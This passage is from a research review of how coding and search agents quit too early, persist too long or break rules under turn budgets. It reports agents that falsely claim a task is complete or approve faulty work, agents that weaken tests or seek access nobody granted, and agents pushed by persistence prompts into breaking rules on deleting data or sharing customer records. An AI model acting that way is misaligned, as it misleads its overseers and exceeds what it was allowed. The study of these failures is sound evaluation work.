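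In the basic harness, an agent worked until it ended its own run or ran out of time, and the best agent averaged 21%. Starace and colleagues read several of the logs and found that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently finished early, claiming either that the replication was complete or that it had met a problem it couldn't solve. Because they read only a sample, their finding can't be used to estimate what share of all runs ended early.

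Starace and colleagues then tested three models in a harness that removed the option to finish early and used new prompts that told the agent to work in small steps. The table gives average scores in percent before and after the change, along with scores for two kinds of requirement: writing the right code and getting it to run.

| Model | Overall | Writing the code | Running the code |
|---|---|---|---|
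| o3-mini | 2.6 → 8.5 | 5.1 → 16.4 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| o1 | 13.2 → 24.4 | 19.5 → 43.3 | 5.7 → 4.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 → 16.1 | 35.4 → 27.5 | 1.8 → 1.1 |

OpenAI's o1 improved on all 20 papers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on 14 of them. Claude hadn't usually finished early, so blocking early finishes couldn't help it much, but the new prompts still changed how it worked. Starace and colleagues suspect that the prompts suited OpenAI's models better, and that Claude might have beaten o1 in a harness that only blocked early finishing. Testing that harness would also show how much of o1's gain came from the prompts.

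The two models that improved did so by writing more code, but they got no better at running it. Scores for matching the papers' results stayed below 1% for all three models. Forcing the agents to continue therefore produced more of the work they already tended to do, without the testing and repair a successful replication needs.

Most of the 12 hours may also have added little. In a longer test on four of the papers, o1's score mostly leveled off after the first hour, while the human researchers improved slowly and overtook it after 24 hours. Across the benchmark, o1 averaged 24.4% with 12 hours and 26.0% with 36. An o1 run that ended after three hours might therefore have lost few points, despite leaving most of its budget unused. Premature quitting fits the results best if the basic runs ended very early, before o1 had written most of the code it could.

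### Stopping short of a count

PaperBench agents don't see the list of requirements, so they have to judge for themselves when a replication is complete. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity by telling the agent exactly how many items to deliver. In its main set of 36 tasks, the agent has to search one of three Python projects for 10, 25, 50 or 100 files or other items that fit a description. It submits what it finds and gets feedback from a hidden checker. The budget ranges from 30 steps for 10 items to 180 steps for 100.

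Cai and colleagues count a run as stopped prematurely if the agent asks the user for help or gives up before reaching the target. They count false claims of completion separately. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in each way for two models, both on the LangGraph agent framework. The memory version adds a record of past actions, searches and submissions. The state-tracking version blocks the agent's attempts to stop early and also manages its searches and submissions.

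| Model and harness | Reached the target | Stopped early | Ran out of budget | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini, standard | 8 | 0 | 92 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, memory | 6 | 58 | 0 | 36 |
| gpt-5.4, standard | 17 | 58 | 25 | 0 |
| gpt-5.4, memory | 72 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-5.4, state tracking | 78 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

In the standard harness, the weaker model never stopped early, but it almost always ran out of steps, mainly because it kept submitting the same items. The stronger model stopped early in 21 of 36 runs. A low rate of early stopping therefore doesn't show that an agent is good.

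Refusing to let the agent stop had mixed results. With gpt-5.4 on LangGraph, it raised successes only from 6 to 8, even though 21 runs had stopped early without it. On Cai and colleagues' own framework, the same change raised gpt-5.4's successes from 11 to 17.

A second set of tasks, in which each item was a small check or repair, shows that an agent can miss its target without having quit too soon. On Cai and colleagues' own framework, gpt-5.4 completed no items in any of its 24 runs and stopped early in 11 of them. When the harness blocked early stopping, the agent used its full budget every time and still completed nothing, so stopping early had saved steps without losing any completed items. With gpt-4.1, blocking early stops raised the average number of completed items from 0.9 to 2.4, but no run reached its target.

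State tracking had a much larger effect on the search tasks, raising success to between 69% and 78% for all three models on both frameworks. Cai and colleagues attribute this to keeping verified progress visible, but their harness also did some of the agent's work. It removed duplicate submissions, moved repeated searches to the next unseen page, and kept a buffer of documents from earlier searches for submission. In a breakdown with gpt-4.1, removing duplicates was no better than blocking early stops, which gave 39% success. Remembering search pages gave 44%. The full system reached 72%, and removing only the buffer lowered success by 28 percentage points.

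The memory version is better evidence about the effect of progress information because it didn't block stops or filter submissions. It halved gpt-5.4's early stops and raised its success from 17% to 72%. With gpt-4.1-mini, the same information greatly reduced duplicates but led to many early stops and no gain in success. Progress information seems to help an agent only if the model can act on it.

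Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, each reached the target on seven of nine 50-item tasks but only three of nine 100-item tasks, even though both could use a tool to check their current status. Prompting them to keep a checklist of accepted items, finished searches and the number remaining didn't change either result. With nine tasks per condition, though, the test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

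### Expecting to run out

Agents may also stop because they expect to run out of budget. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes this in a coding agent. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that it was near the end of its context window, it began summarizing its progress and settled on fixes more quickly. It also took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, even when it had plenty of room. Cognition called this behavior "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

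Instructions at the start of the conversation didn't solve the problem, so Cognition repeated them at the end of the prompt. Its engineers also turned on a beta option that gave the model a context window of 1 million tokens, but they capped use at 200,000. The model then behaved normally.

The model's ordinary window is also 200,000 tokens, so the enforced budget was about the same in both setups. The larger window gave the model reason to expect more room, and its behavior changed with this believed budget. This is also evidence against a habit of stopping at a fixed length, like the one Teknium and colleagues trained into a reasoning model. Such a habit would have persisted in the larger window, because sessions could still reach the same length.

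It's unclear how the model estimated how much room it had left. According to Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, a set of third-party course notes, Sonnet 4.5 receives a token budget at the start of a session and an update after each tool call. If Devin's sessions included these messages, the larger window may also have changed the budget they stated.

Cognition's account comes from engineers fixing a product, and it gives no rates of early stopping with and without the larger window. The team was also changing its prompts at about the same time, and the beta option might have altered the model's behavior in ways unrelated to its estimate of the remaining budget.

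Even a careful version of this test would show only that the model responds to the budget it expects, not how it learned to do so. Truncated training runs could have taught it, but so could demonstrations in which an agent wraps up as its context window fills, or training that rewarded good summaries before a handover. To show that a training limit was the cause, a developer would have to fill in a grid like the one described earlier, giving every model the same budget information. Cognition couldn't do this because it didn't train the model.

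Later reports suggest that the behavior became less common. Engineers at Anthropic found that compaction wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5, because an agent continuing from a shortened history could still wrap up early. They had to clear the context completely and start a fresh agent with written handover notes. They dropped these resets with the next model they used, Opus 4.5, because the behavior had largely disappeared. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, describing the behavior as gone when Opus 4.5 ran in the same harness. Neither report is a controlled comparison, and the two models differ in too many ways to tell which change in training mattered.

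According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Fable 5 still occasionally suggests a new session, offers to summarize and hand over, or cuts its work short during very long sessions. This happens most often when the harness displays a countdown of remaining tokens. The guide recommends hiding the countdown or, if that isn't possible, telling the model that it has ample context left. The link to the countdown is further evidence that the expected budget matters, although harnesses that show one may differ in other ways.

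The same guide describes another rare kind of early stop that may be unrelated to budgets. Deep into a session, the model sometimes announces its next step without making the tool call for it, or asks for permission when it already has enough information to continue. A short message telling it to go on is usually enough. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* also lists early stopping in long agent prompts as a topic in its guide to another recent model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

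### Possible causes

None of these evaluations varied the training, so the cause of early stopping is still unknown. At least five explanations are plausible, and more than one may apply to the same agent.

If a trainer gives truncated runs a reward of 0, submitting a plausible patch can be safer than continuing to test it, as in the earlier example of an agent with two turns left. The experiments by Lai and colleagues and by Setlur and colleagues showed this kind of effect in image search and mathematics. To test for this cause in a coding agent, a developer could train two versions that differ only in how the algorithm treats truncated runs. If the version without the penalty works longer before submitting, the penalty was at least partly responsible for the early stopping. The effect should be weak on tasks that rarely reach the training limit.

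A length penalty, by contrast, discourages extra work even far from the limit. If success earns a reward of 1 and each turn subtracts 0.005, another 20 turns subtract 0.1, so they raise the expected reward only if they raise the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. An agent trained this way should also skip useful work on easy tasks that never come near the limit. The clearest evidence would be that the agent stops later after the trainer lowers the penalty and leaves the limit unchanged. A simple penalty per token can't explain Cognition's observation by itself, because the penalty per token would be the same in either window.

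Agents can also stop early because they copy the stopping points of short demonstrations. The evidence from earlier sections is mixed. The terminal agent trained on the shortest examples gave up too easily, but Teknium and colleagues' model often reasoned well past the length of its training examples. If imitation is the cause, the agent should stop early after fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning, and should stop later if it is fine-tuned on longer demonstrations of the same tasks.

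An agent could stop early because it misjudges whether its work is complete, even without any pressure from a budget. Some PaperBench agents in the basic harness claimed to have finished the entire replication, although no model's average score in that harness exceeded 21%. Engineers at Anthropic also found that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre. In one of their tests, a single agent built a program for making video games, but the characters in the games didn't respond to the controls. Even when Claude's only job was to test an application, it sometimes found real faults and then produced reasons to approve the work anyway.

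An evaluator can check whether an agent stopped early because it misjudged its work as complete by asking it, just before it stops, how likely the work is to pass. High confidence in work that fails suggests the agent misjudged it, while an agent that expects to fail must be stopping for another reason. An agent that misjudged its work should also continue if it is shown a failing test, even if its budget stays the same. Misjudged completion doesn't explain the 11 early stops by gpt-5.4 in Cai and colleagues' repair tasks, because the agent never falsely claimed to have finished.

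An agent may instead have lost track of what it has done. Duplicate submissions are one sign of this, and most of gpt-5.4's submissions on LangGraph repeated items it had already submitted. The best test is to give the agent an accurate list of finished and remaining work, without blocking its exit or doing any of the work for it. If early stops then become rare, losing track was probably the cause. Cai and colleagues' memory version comes close to this test, and its results suggest that losing track caused about half of gpt-5.4's early stops on the search tasks. The agent submitted almost no duplicates in this version but still stopped early in 10 of 36 runs, so those stops probably had another cause.

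## Continuing when the agent should stop

An agent can also waste its budget through over-persistence, which means continuing after its own evidence shows that it should finish, stop or ask for help. An agent that keeps retrying an edit to a file it has no permission to change is over-persistent, even if it has 100 turns left. Unlike premature quitting, which leaves budget unused, over-persistence wastes more turns as the budget grows.

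### How a training limit can hide the problem

Suppose a coding agent gets stuck on turn 10 and then has a 0.5% chance of giving up on each later turn. On average, it wastes 44 turns with a 60-turn limit, 101 with a 150-turn limit, and 200 with no limit, even though its policy is the same in all three cases. The 60-turn limit ends 78% of the stuck runs, so a developer who looked only at runs with that limit might not notice how rarely the agent stops by itself.

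An agent rewarded only for completing tasks gets little practice in stopping. If a task is impossible, every attempt scores 0, whether the agent reports the obstacle on turn 12 or keeps trying until the cutoff, so the task gives a group-relative method no training signal. If a task is solvable, an agent that stops to ask for unnecessary help also scores 0, while one that continues sometimes scores 1, so training discourages asking for help.

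Penalizing truncation can teach agents to submit early when they have something that might pass. Submitting an untested patch is better than running out of turns, but an agent that can't edit the source code scores 0 either way, so it gains nothing by stopping early. The habit of submitting early could still carry over to tasks the agent can't complete, so a short training limit might reduce over-persistence or have no effect on it.

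A trainer could reward the agent for reporting an obstacle, but rewarding every report could teach it to give up on solvable tasks. If a report earned 0.2, success earned 1 and failure earned 0, the agent would do best to give up whenever its chance of success fell below 20%. Rewarding a report only when the task is blocked avoids this, but the trainer then has to know which tasks are blocked.

### Carrying on after seeing enough

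In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built ImpasseBench, a benchmark of tasks with known obstacles. They started from 102 solvable repair tasks in ten Python repositories and introduced one of twelve faults. Six of the faults require outside help, such as a source folder that the agent can't write to. Three prevent testing but still let the agent edit the code, two clear up if the agent retries, and in the last, the reported bug is already gone. Agents had 80 steps and could end a run at any time by declaring the work finished but unverified. Chen and colleagues collected 19,371 runs across eight models and two sets of tools.

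In each run with a lasting fault, a program marks the step $t^*$ at which the agent has seen enough to know what is wrong. For most faults, the agent must have seen both a failure and its cause. If a software package is missing, the agent must also have tried and failed to install it. If the agent loses its sandbox, the isolated environment in which its commands run, three calls must fail in a row, because the temporary version of this fault clears after two.

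In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash tried to fix a bug in a folder that belonged to the administrator account. By step 5 its edit had failed, it had seen who owned the folder, and the system had refused its attempt to change the permissions. It carried on until it had used all 80 steps. To measure this kind of effort, Chen and colleagues calculate the share of the remaining budget that the agent spends on further tool calls,

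$$S=\frac{N_{\text{post}}}{B-t^*},$$

where $N_{\text{post}}$ is the number of valid tool calls after $t^*$ and $B$ is the budget of 80 steps. An agent that made 60 more calls after step 5 would have used 60/75, or 80%, of what it had left.

When a fault required outside help, agents collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, at step 7.5 on average, but 33.5% of runs still exhausted the 80-step budget. Agents typically made another 38.9 tool calls after that point, and only about a fifth of runs ended within ten steps of it. An 18-step limit would have cut off most of these runs, and their logs would have looked like ordinary truncation. The 80-step limit rarely interfered with normal work, since 98.5% of runs with no fault or a temporary one finished within it.

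A few more checks may be reasonable after $t^*$, since reaching it doesn't prove that a repair is impossible. But the four models that often reached the limit continued for a median of 66 to 74 steps, which is hard to explain as caution. These models also differed in how often they repeated calls. When the sandbox disappeared for good, 79% of Kimi K2.5's later calls exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 6% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

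In 3.8% of runs, the agent tried to get past the obstacle by improper means, such as seeking access nobody had granted it or weakening the project's tests. All of these attempts came after $t^*$. Agents made about five times as many calls after that point as before it, so most of the attempts would fall there by chance, though probably not all. Chen and colleagues conclude that over-persistence drives these attempts, but the differences between models suggest it is only part of the explanation. Haiku 4.5 reached the limit in 90% of runs and made an improper attempt in fewer than 1%, while GPT-5.6 Sol never reached the limit but made an improper attempt in 4%.

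### Giving the agent a way to hand over

Chen and colleagues repeated the runs with an extra tool that ends the run and sends a person a ticket describing the obstacle, and told the agents to use it for lasting problems that the agents couldn't fix themselves. Among pairs of runs that had sufficient evidence both with and without the tool, the share that exhausted the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Tool calls after $t^*$ fell from 38.9 to 17.5. Agents still reached $t^*$ at about step 7.5, so the change was in how they responded to the evidence.

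The table shows the results by model for the faults that require outside help.

| Model | Reached limit without tool (%) | Reached limit with tool (%) | Calls after $t^*$ without tool | Change in calls with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 25.8 | 66.0 | −30.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1 | 13.8 | 67.9 | −45.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8 | 12.2 | 59.5 | −30.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 0.5 | 56.2 | −42.4 |
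| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 21.9 | −4.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6 | 0.0 | 14.6 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.1 | −6.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.5 | −8.9 |

The average is about a third, but models vary widely, and general coding ability doesn't explain the variation. Qwen3-Coder 30B solved the fewest tasks when nothing was broken, yet it almost never reached the limit because it usually declared its work finished but unverified.

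The agents could already stop honestly without the new tool, so the large improvements for Haiku and Kimi suggest that their persistence depended heavily on the options and instructions they were given, more than on a fixed habit of using every available step. Because the tool and its instructions were introduced together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

An easy way to hand off a task can also make agents give up too soon. When the sandbox failed temporarily, agents filed a ticket without changing any code in ten runs, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of these runs were from GPT-5.6 Terra. Its success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, a net loss of about 13 repairs in 204 runs, and the nine handoffs account for most of that loss.

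Tickets also don't always give the recipient enough information to continue the work. GPT-5.6 Terra, acting as a judge, rated 74.1% of the tickets for lasting faults as sufficient. Agents nearly always described the obstacle and the help they needed, but 35.7% of tickets gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already done or tested.

Qwen3-Coder 30B filed a ticket in only 19.7% of runs with a lasting fault. Chen and colleagues therefore added a program to its harness that detected combinations of errors that suggested a lasting fault and reminded the agent to review what it could still do. They tested it on 102 new repair tasks, and this time the harness removed the obstacle after a valid ticket so that the agent could resume. The share of runs with a valid ticket rose from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the share of tasks repaired from 7.6% to 21.8%. Results on tasks without a fault barely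 changed. Stopping at the right time can therefore help an agent complete more work, as long as someone responds to the ticket.

### Stopping at a deadline instead of on evidence

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, found a similar gap in question answering. Agents had eight actions to answer questions that required two facts, and in some runs their search tool returned only irrelevant text. For each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful. All seven agents called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven then answered at most 7% of the questions.

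The agents often had enough information to attempt an answer. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated five results in a row as useless. It answered only one of these questions on its own, but when the harness made it answer after the fifth one, it got 114 right.

Success rates alone can't show what makes an agent stop. An agent that stops after five useless results may score the same as one that always stops on its last action, until the limit changes. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare two histories at the same step, using

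$$\Delta = P(\text{answer}\mid \text{every result judged useless}) - P(\text{answer}\mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful}).$$

$\Delta$ is zero for an agent that stops at a fixed time and positive if an unbroken run of useless results makes the agent more likely to stop. For four open models with no special instructions, $\Delta$ was between −0.11 and −0.02, so a longer run of useless results didn't make them more likely to answer. A harness rule that left answering as the only option after five useless results raised $\Delta$ to between +0.33 and +0.37.

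The original prompt didn't mention the limit or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so some of the extra searching may have been reasonable. When Zhang and colleagues stated both, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave most of their answers on the last action. Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 actions moved these answers to the new deadline and roughly doubled the number of tool calls on a failing source, with no gain in success. The harness rule kept the stopping point fixed. With eight actions, however, stating the budget did about as well as the rule for two of the three small models and better for the third. The main advantage of stopping on evidence in these tests was that a larger budget didn't automatically lead to more tool calls.

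### When the harness demands completion

Developers often tell agents to keep going until a task is done, and some harnesses send an agent back to work when it tries to stop. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect on agents that can't finish a task without breaking a rule. In each of its three tasks, the user's instruction conflicts with a documented constraint on deleting records, releasing software or sharing customer data, and the agent can stop and report the conflict.

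In the persistence condition, the prompt included an instruction not to leave the task unfinished, and the harness sent the agent back to the task up to six times if it stopped before reaching the goal. Across four models, violations rose from 56 of 192 runs (29.2%) to 112 of 192 (58.3%). They rose from 38.9% to 68.8% in the three open-weights models and from zero to 27.1% in the one commercial model. The ordinary harness already encouraged completion, so the comparison measures the effect of additional pressure.

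The design also gives the agent more opportunities to break the rule. An agent that stops correctly hasn't reached the goal, so the harness sends it back. An agent with a 10% chance of breaking the rule on each attempt would break it at least once in 52% of runs with seven attempts. Some of the increase could therefore come from the extra attempts, even if the pressure didn't change how the agent made each decision. With only three tasks, the exact rates also depend heavily on how Lee and colleagues wrote each task.

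The same pressure can help when a task has a valid solution. On ten hard optimization problems, it raised the share of runs with a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9%, although agents made 2.5 times as many tool calls. The average quality of their best solutions stopped improving by the fourth time the harness sent them back. A developer who tested only solvable problems would see the benefit but miss the increase in violations.

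Adding a simulated user lowered the violation rate, and the size of the drop depended on what the user said. With the persistence instructions still in place, the rate in the three open-weights models was 68.8% without a user. It fell to 41.7% when the user asked the agent to justify its actions, 47.2% when the user's turns only reported that there was no response, and 48.6% when the user only agreed. When the user expressed trust and told the agent to carry on, the rate was 65.3%, about the same as with no user. In every run with a user, the harness also held the agent's first change to a file or database for approval, which may account for some of the drop.

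*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 97 workplace scenarios and 12 open models, for 13,968 runs. Each scenario had two versions, one with the rule in an internal document and one where the user stated it. Persistence again meant instructions to complete the task and up to six reminders to continue, called re-prompts.

| Where the rule appears | Violations without persistence (%) | Violations with persistence (%) |
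|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2 | 43.6 |
| User's instruction | 4.7 | 8.5 |

Violations increased in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position. In 98.3% of the violations of documented rules under persistence, the relevant passage had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. Violation rates for documented rules under persistence varied widely by model, from 1.0% to 89.7%.

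Lee and colleagues checked whether extra chances alone caused the increase by running a version in which the harness sent the agent back with an automated notice but no instruction to continue. In 23 of the 24 combinations, violations did not differ significantly from those in the version without persistence. This is good evidence that the instruction mattered, but weaker evidence about long runs, because agents that received only the notice did little extra work. They made a median of 24 tool calls, compared with 22 without persistence and 41 with it.

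The initial instructions also had an effect before any re-prompt. In 439 pairs of runs, the agent broke the rule only under persistence, and in half of these it did so before the first re-prompt. Lee and colleagues conclude that re-prompts account for at most half of the added violations. However, the reported rates imply that in about 83 other pairs, the agent broke the rule only without persistence. Some of the 439 pairs must therefore also reflect chance differences between runs. If most of those chance violations came before the first re-prompt, re-prompts could account for somewhat more than half of the net increase.

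### What training might have contributed

None of these benchmarks varies the training budget. Chen and colleagues plausibly attribute over-persistence to training for completion, but they tested finished models whose training they didn't control. The benchmark results fit three explanations for why Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 ran to 80 steps: a limit during training may always have ended their runs when they got stuck, their training may have lacked blocked tasks, or it may have deliberately encouraged them to keep trying.

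Persistence that a prompt produces may also differ from persistence that an agent learns. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee and colleagues explicitly avoid equating the two. *Unfinished-Bench* didn't include models that are trained for long runs and persist without reminders.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that often kept trying when it met restrictions that had made earlier models stop and return to the user. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and restored it after adding safeguards that monitor whole runs. It recommends that evaluations reflect the length of runs in real deployment.

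That account links persistence to a model trained for long tasks, but the model differed from its predecessors in many ways. A controlled test could use the grid of training and test budgets described earlier and add blocked tasks to the test. If agents trained under short limits continued longest after $t^*$, the training limit would be a likely cause. To test whether lack of practice contributes, a developer could hold the limit fixed and train one agent with blocked tasks that reward an accurate report and another without them. The test should also include temporary faults, since an agent that had learned to report every error would otherwise appear to have succeeded.

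### Loops in the harness code

A run can also continue indefinitely because of a programming error, even if the model would have stopped. Hou, Wang and colleagues (*When Agents Do Not Stop*, 2026) searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for infinite agentic loops, which they define as cycles that can repeatedly trigger model calls, tools or other agents without an effective limit. Their analysis program flagged 74 possible cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, across 47 projects.

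In one project, the code prompts a model for a plan and retries if it can't parse the answer. It ignores the error and sets no maximum number of attempts, so a recurring formatting mistake would keep the loop going, even though the model may finish its answer each time. Unlimited retries of this kind made up 17 of the 68 cases. Another 16 involved repeated tool calls, and 14 involved conversations between agents with no limit on turns.

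All 68 cases lacked an effective limit, even though the common agent frameworks provide settings for one. A limit can also be in the wrong place. For example, if an agent may take at most 20 turns per run, but an outer program restarts it until a separate evaluator approves the result, the total number of turns is unlimited.

The 47 projects are 0.7% of those examined. Hou and colleagues looked for code that could loop, not for runs that had looped, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often agents get stuck. They also excluded cases in which an agent makes no progress for reasons that the code doesn't reveal, which would include learned over-persistence.

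A missing limit and an over-persistent model can occur together. In 26 of the 68 cases, the loop ends only if the model stops requesting more work, so an over-persistent model would make the missing limit more harmful. The log of a long run usually shows which problem is present. If the model gave a final answer and the code called it again, the harness kept the run going. If the model kept requesting tools after it had evidence that they couldn't help, the cause lies at least partly in its policy. A limit on the total number of calls would stop either kind of run, but an over-persistent agent would still waste the budget the limit allowed.

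## Working with a smaller budget than in training

A tight limit keeps an agent from wasting turns, but it can also interrupt useful work. For example, a user who needs a quick reply may allow an agent three turns when its training allowed ten. The harness may then cut the agent off before it has answered. Even if the agent answers in time, it may do badly because it follows a strategy that works only in a longer run, such as submitting a rough attempt and relying on later turns to fix it.

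### Cut off before answering

Liang and colleagues use the term catastrophic truncation for a run that hits its limit before the agent has given any valid answer. It happens when the run would otherwise have continued past the limit. On the last permitted turn, the only useful action is to answer, but a budget-blind agent has no information that the turn is its last, so it may request another tool call instead.

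Their main example is Mini-o3, the image-searching agent, whose accuracy on the hard questions in VisualProbe falls from 48.0% with 32 turns to 26.5% with four. Almost all of this fall seems to come from losing correct answers that need more than four turns. When Lai and colleagues tested the agent, 53.3% of its correct answers on these questions took fewer than four turns. A budget-blind agent would still reach those answers under a four-turn limit, giving an accuracy of 25.6% (53.3% of 48.0%), close to the measured 26.5%. The estimate is rough because it combines two evaluations and leaves out answers that came on the fourth turn.

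The 21.5-point fall overstates the effect of a budget mismatch, though, because Mini-o3 trained with six turns rather than 32. Lai and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising with the turn limit, so the drop from six turns to four must be smaller.

Comparing Mini-o3 with the model it was trained from shows how much of the benefit of training remains with a smaller budget. The original model answers without zooming in. V\* and HR-Bench test whether a model can see small details in large images, and MME-RealWorld tests whether it can answer questions about real-world scenes.

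| Accuracy (%) | Untrained model | Mini-o3, 4 turns | Mini-o3, 32 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualProbe, hard | 23.9 | 26.5 | 48.0 |
| V\* | 75.5 | 79.2 | 88.2 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 68.2 | 68.9 | 77.5 |
| MME-RealWorld | 57.3 | 50.1 | 65.5 |

With four turns, the trained agent loses most of its advantage, and on MME-RealWorld it does worse than the model it started from. Liang and colleagues also applied the Mini-o3 recipe to two newer models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. With four turns, both agents scored below their untrained versions on V\* and HR-Bench. The larger agent also lost more. On the hard VisualProbe questions, it led the smaller one by 55.4% to 46.3% with 32 turns, but both scored about 25% with four.

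Masking truncated attempts in training probably makes Mini-o3 more likely to run out of turns before answering, because it removes the penalty for doing so. In the version trained without masking, 69.4% of correct answers took fewer than four turns, so a four-turn limit would eliminate a smaller share of them than in the masked version.

A harness can prevent missing answers without changing the model. *Neos* (2026), for example, describes an agent that searches the web and inspects images. On turn 50 of 50, the harness disables the agent's tools and prompts it to give its best-supported answer from the evidence it has collected.

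A forced answer may still be wrong if the evidence is incomplete. Liang and colleagues trained their own agent to answer when its turns run out. In one four-turn run they describe, the agent was asked which way a person in a plaid shirt was facing. It hadn't found that person in a crowded park by the cutoff, so it described someone else. Forcing an answer also can't help an agent that used its few turns badly.

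### Ahead with a full budget, behind with a quarter

Zhu and colleagues found evidence of this other problem in tasks where the agent always has an answer by the time it is cut off. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a complete program on each turn, sees the unit test results and revises its code, for up to ten turns. With a quarter of that budget, it can still submit at least two complete programs.

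After GRPO training on this task with the full budget, Qwen3-4B solved 59.0% of problems when tested with the full budget, compared with 48.3% for the untrained model. With a quarter of the budget, the trained model did worse than the untrained one, solving 29.2% compared with 34.0%. A problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds.

The table shows the trained model's lead over the untrained one, in percentage points, on all four tasks and for a larger model, Qwen3-8B. InterCode-SQL is the database task.

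| Task and model size | Quarter budget | Half budget | Full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-MT, 4B | −4.8 | +4.5 | +10.7 |
| DeepCoder-MT, 8B | −11.3 | +2.9 | +9.7 |
| FrozenLake, 4B | −1.6 | +6.0 | +10.8 |
| FrozenLake, 8B | −2.1 | +9.3 | +19.5 |
| BFCL, 4B | −0.5 | +2.0 | +3.8 |
| BFCL, 8B | −1.0 | +4.3 | +7.2 |
| InterCode-SQL, 4B | 0.0 | +3.4 | +12.5 |
| InterCode-SQL, 8B | −2.8 | +5.6 | +8.6 |

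There is strong evidence that a tight budget shrinks the benefit of training, because this happened on every task. The evidence that untrained models can outperform trained ones comes mainly from DeepCoder-MT, where the trained 8B model solved 31.5% of problems with a quarter of the budget, fewer than the untrained 4B model. On the other tasks, the differences at a quarter of the budget are small, and on BFCL neither model reached 5%, too low for a useful comparison. With half the budget, the trained models were ahead on every task.

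The training algorithm also matters. Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with PPO, which trains a second network to estimate the value of each state, and with GiGPO, which compares actions that different runs took from the same state. On DeepCoder-MT, the models trained with these algorithms also fell behind the untrained ones at a quarter of the budget. On FrozenLake, they stayed ahead by 0.6 to 8.2 points.

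A simplified example shows how training could produce a reversal. One agent writes its first program carefully and passes the tests 34% of the time, but each revision has only a 5% chance of fixing a failure. Another agent's first program passes 20% of the time, but each revision has a 15% chance of fixing a failure.

| Turns allowed | Careful first attempt | Better at revising |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 32% |
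| 3 | 40% | 42% |
| 10 | 58% | 81% |

Full-budget training gives the same reward for a program that passes on turn ten as for one that passes on turn two. It therefore favors an agent that passes more often within the full budget, even if its first attempts are worse.

### Comparing single actions

To test whether something like this had happened, Zhu and colleagues compared the actions of the trained and untrained models in identical states. They took these states from the middle of runs by both models, in equal numbers so that neither had an advantage from familiarity. In each state, they sampled 16 next actions from each model and averaged their scores. The main comparison used Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO.

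This method needs a reliable score for a single action, and Zhu and colleagues considered only two of their tasks suitable. In FrozenLake, every move has a known result, so a program can calculate the best outcome still possible after a move, given the turns that remain. The value is multiplied by 0.95 for each further step. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 and the agent is six steps away. If plenty of turns remain, a correct move leaves five steps and is worth $0.95^5\approx 0.77$, while a move in the wrong direction leaves seven and is worth slightly less, $0.95^7\approx 0.70$. If exactly six turns remain, the wrong move is worth 0 because the agent can no longer reach the goal.

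In DeepCoder-MT, an action's score is the share of unit tests that the submitted program passes. Most agent actions have no such score. The value of looking up a customer record, for example, depends on how the agent uses it. Zhu and colleagues also tried using GPT-5.6 Sol to rate actions during training, but its ratings weren't consistently good enough, particularly on BFCL.

The trained model acted better than the untrained one in only 46.8% of states in DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% in FrozenLake. Its average scores were no higher and, if anything, slightly lower. With 512 states, the number that Zhu and colleagues used to track training, two equally good models could easily produce 46.8% by chance, but probably not 42.8%. The safer conclusion is that training didn't improve the average action, even though it made whole runs much more successful.

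Measurements during training show the same pattern. On DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for whole runs rose by 0.331, while the average score for single actions fell by 0.097, or almost ten percentage points in the share of tests passed. The single actions were all tested from states in the untrained model's runs, which may have favored that model. But these states stayed the same throughout training, so changes in them can't explain the decline.

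Results from training with GiGPO provide further support. In FrozenLake, different runs often reach the same square, so GiGPO can compare how well different moves from that square worked. The trained model chose better single actions than the untrained model and kept its lead under a tight budget. In DeepCoder-MT, where two runs rarely reach the same state, GiGPO didn't consistently improve single actions, and the reversal remained.

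### Better at recovering from errors

The trained model did have an advantage after mistakes. Zhu and colleagues introduced these mistakes deliberately. In FrozenLake, they made a random move and kept the resulting state if it was farther from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model alter the code and kept the result if it passed fewer tests. They then compared both models' next actions and let both models continue to the end.

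| Task | States where the trained model acted better (%) | Trained model's final success (%) | Untrained model's final success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
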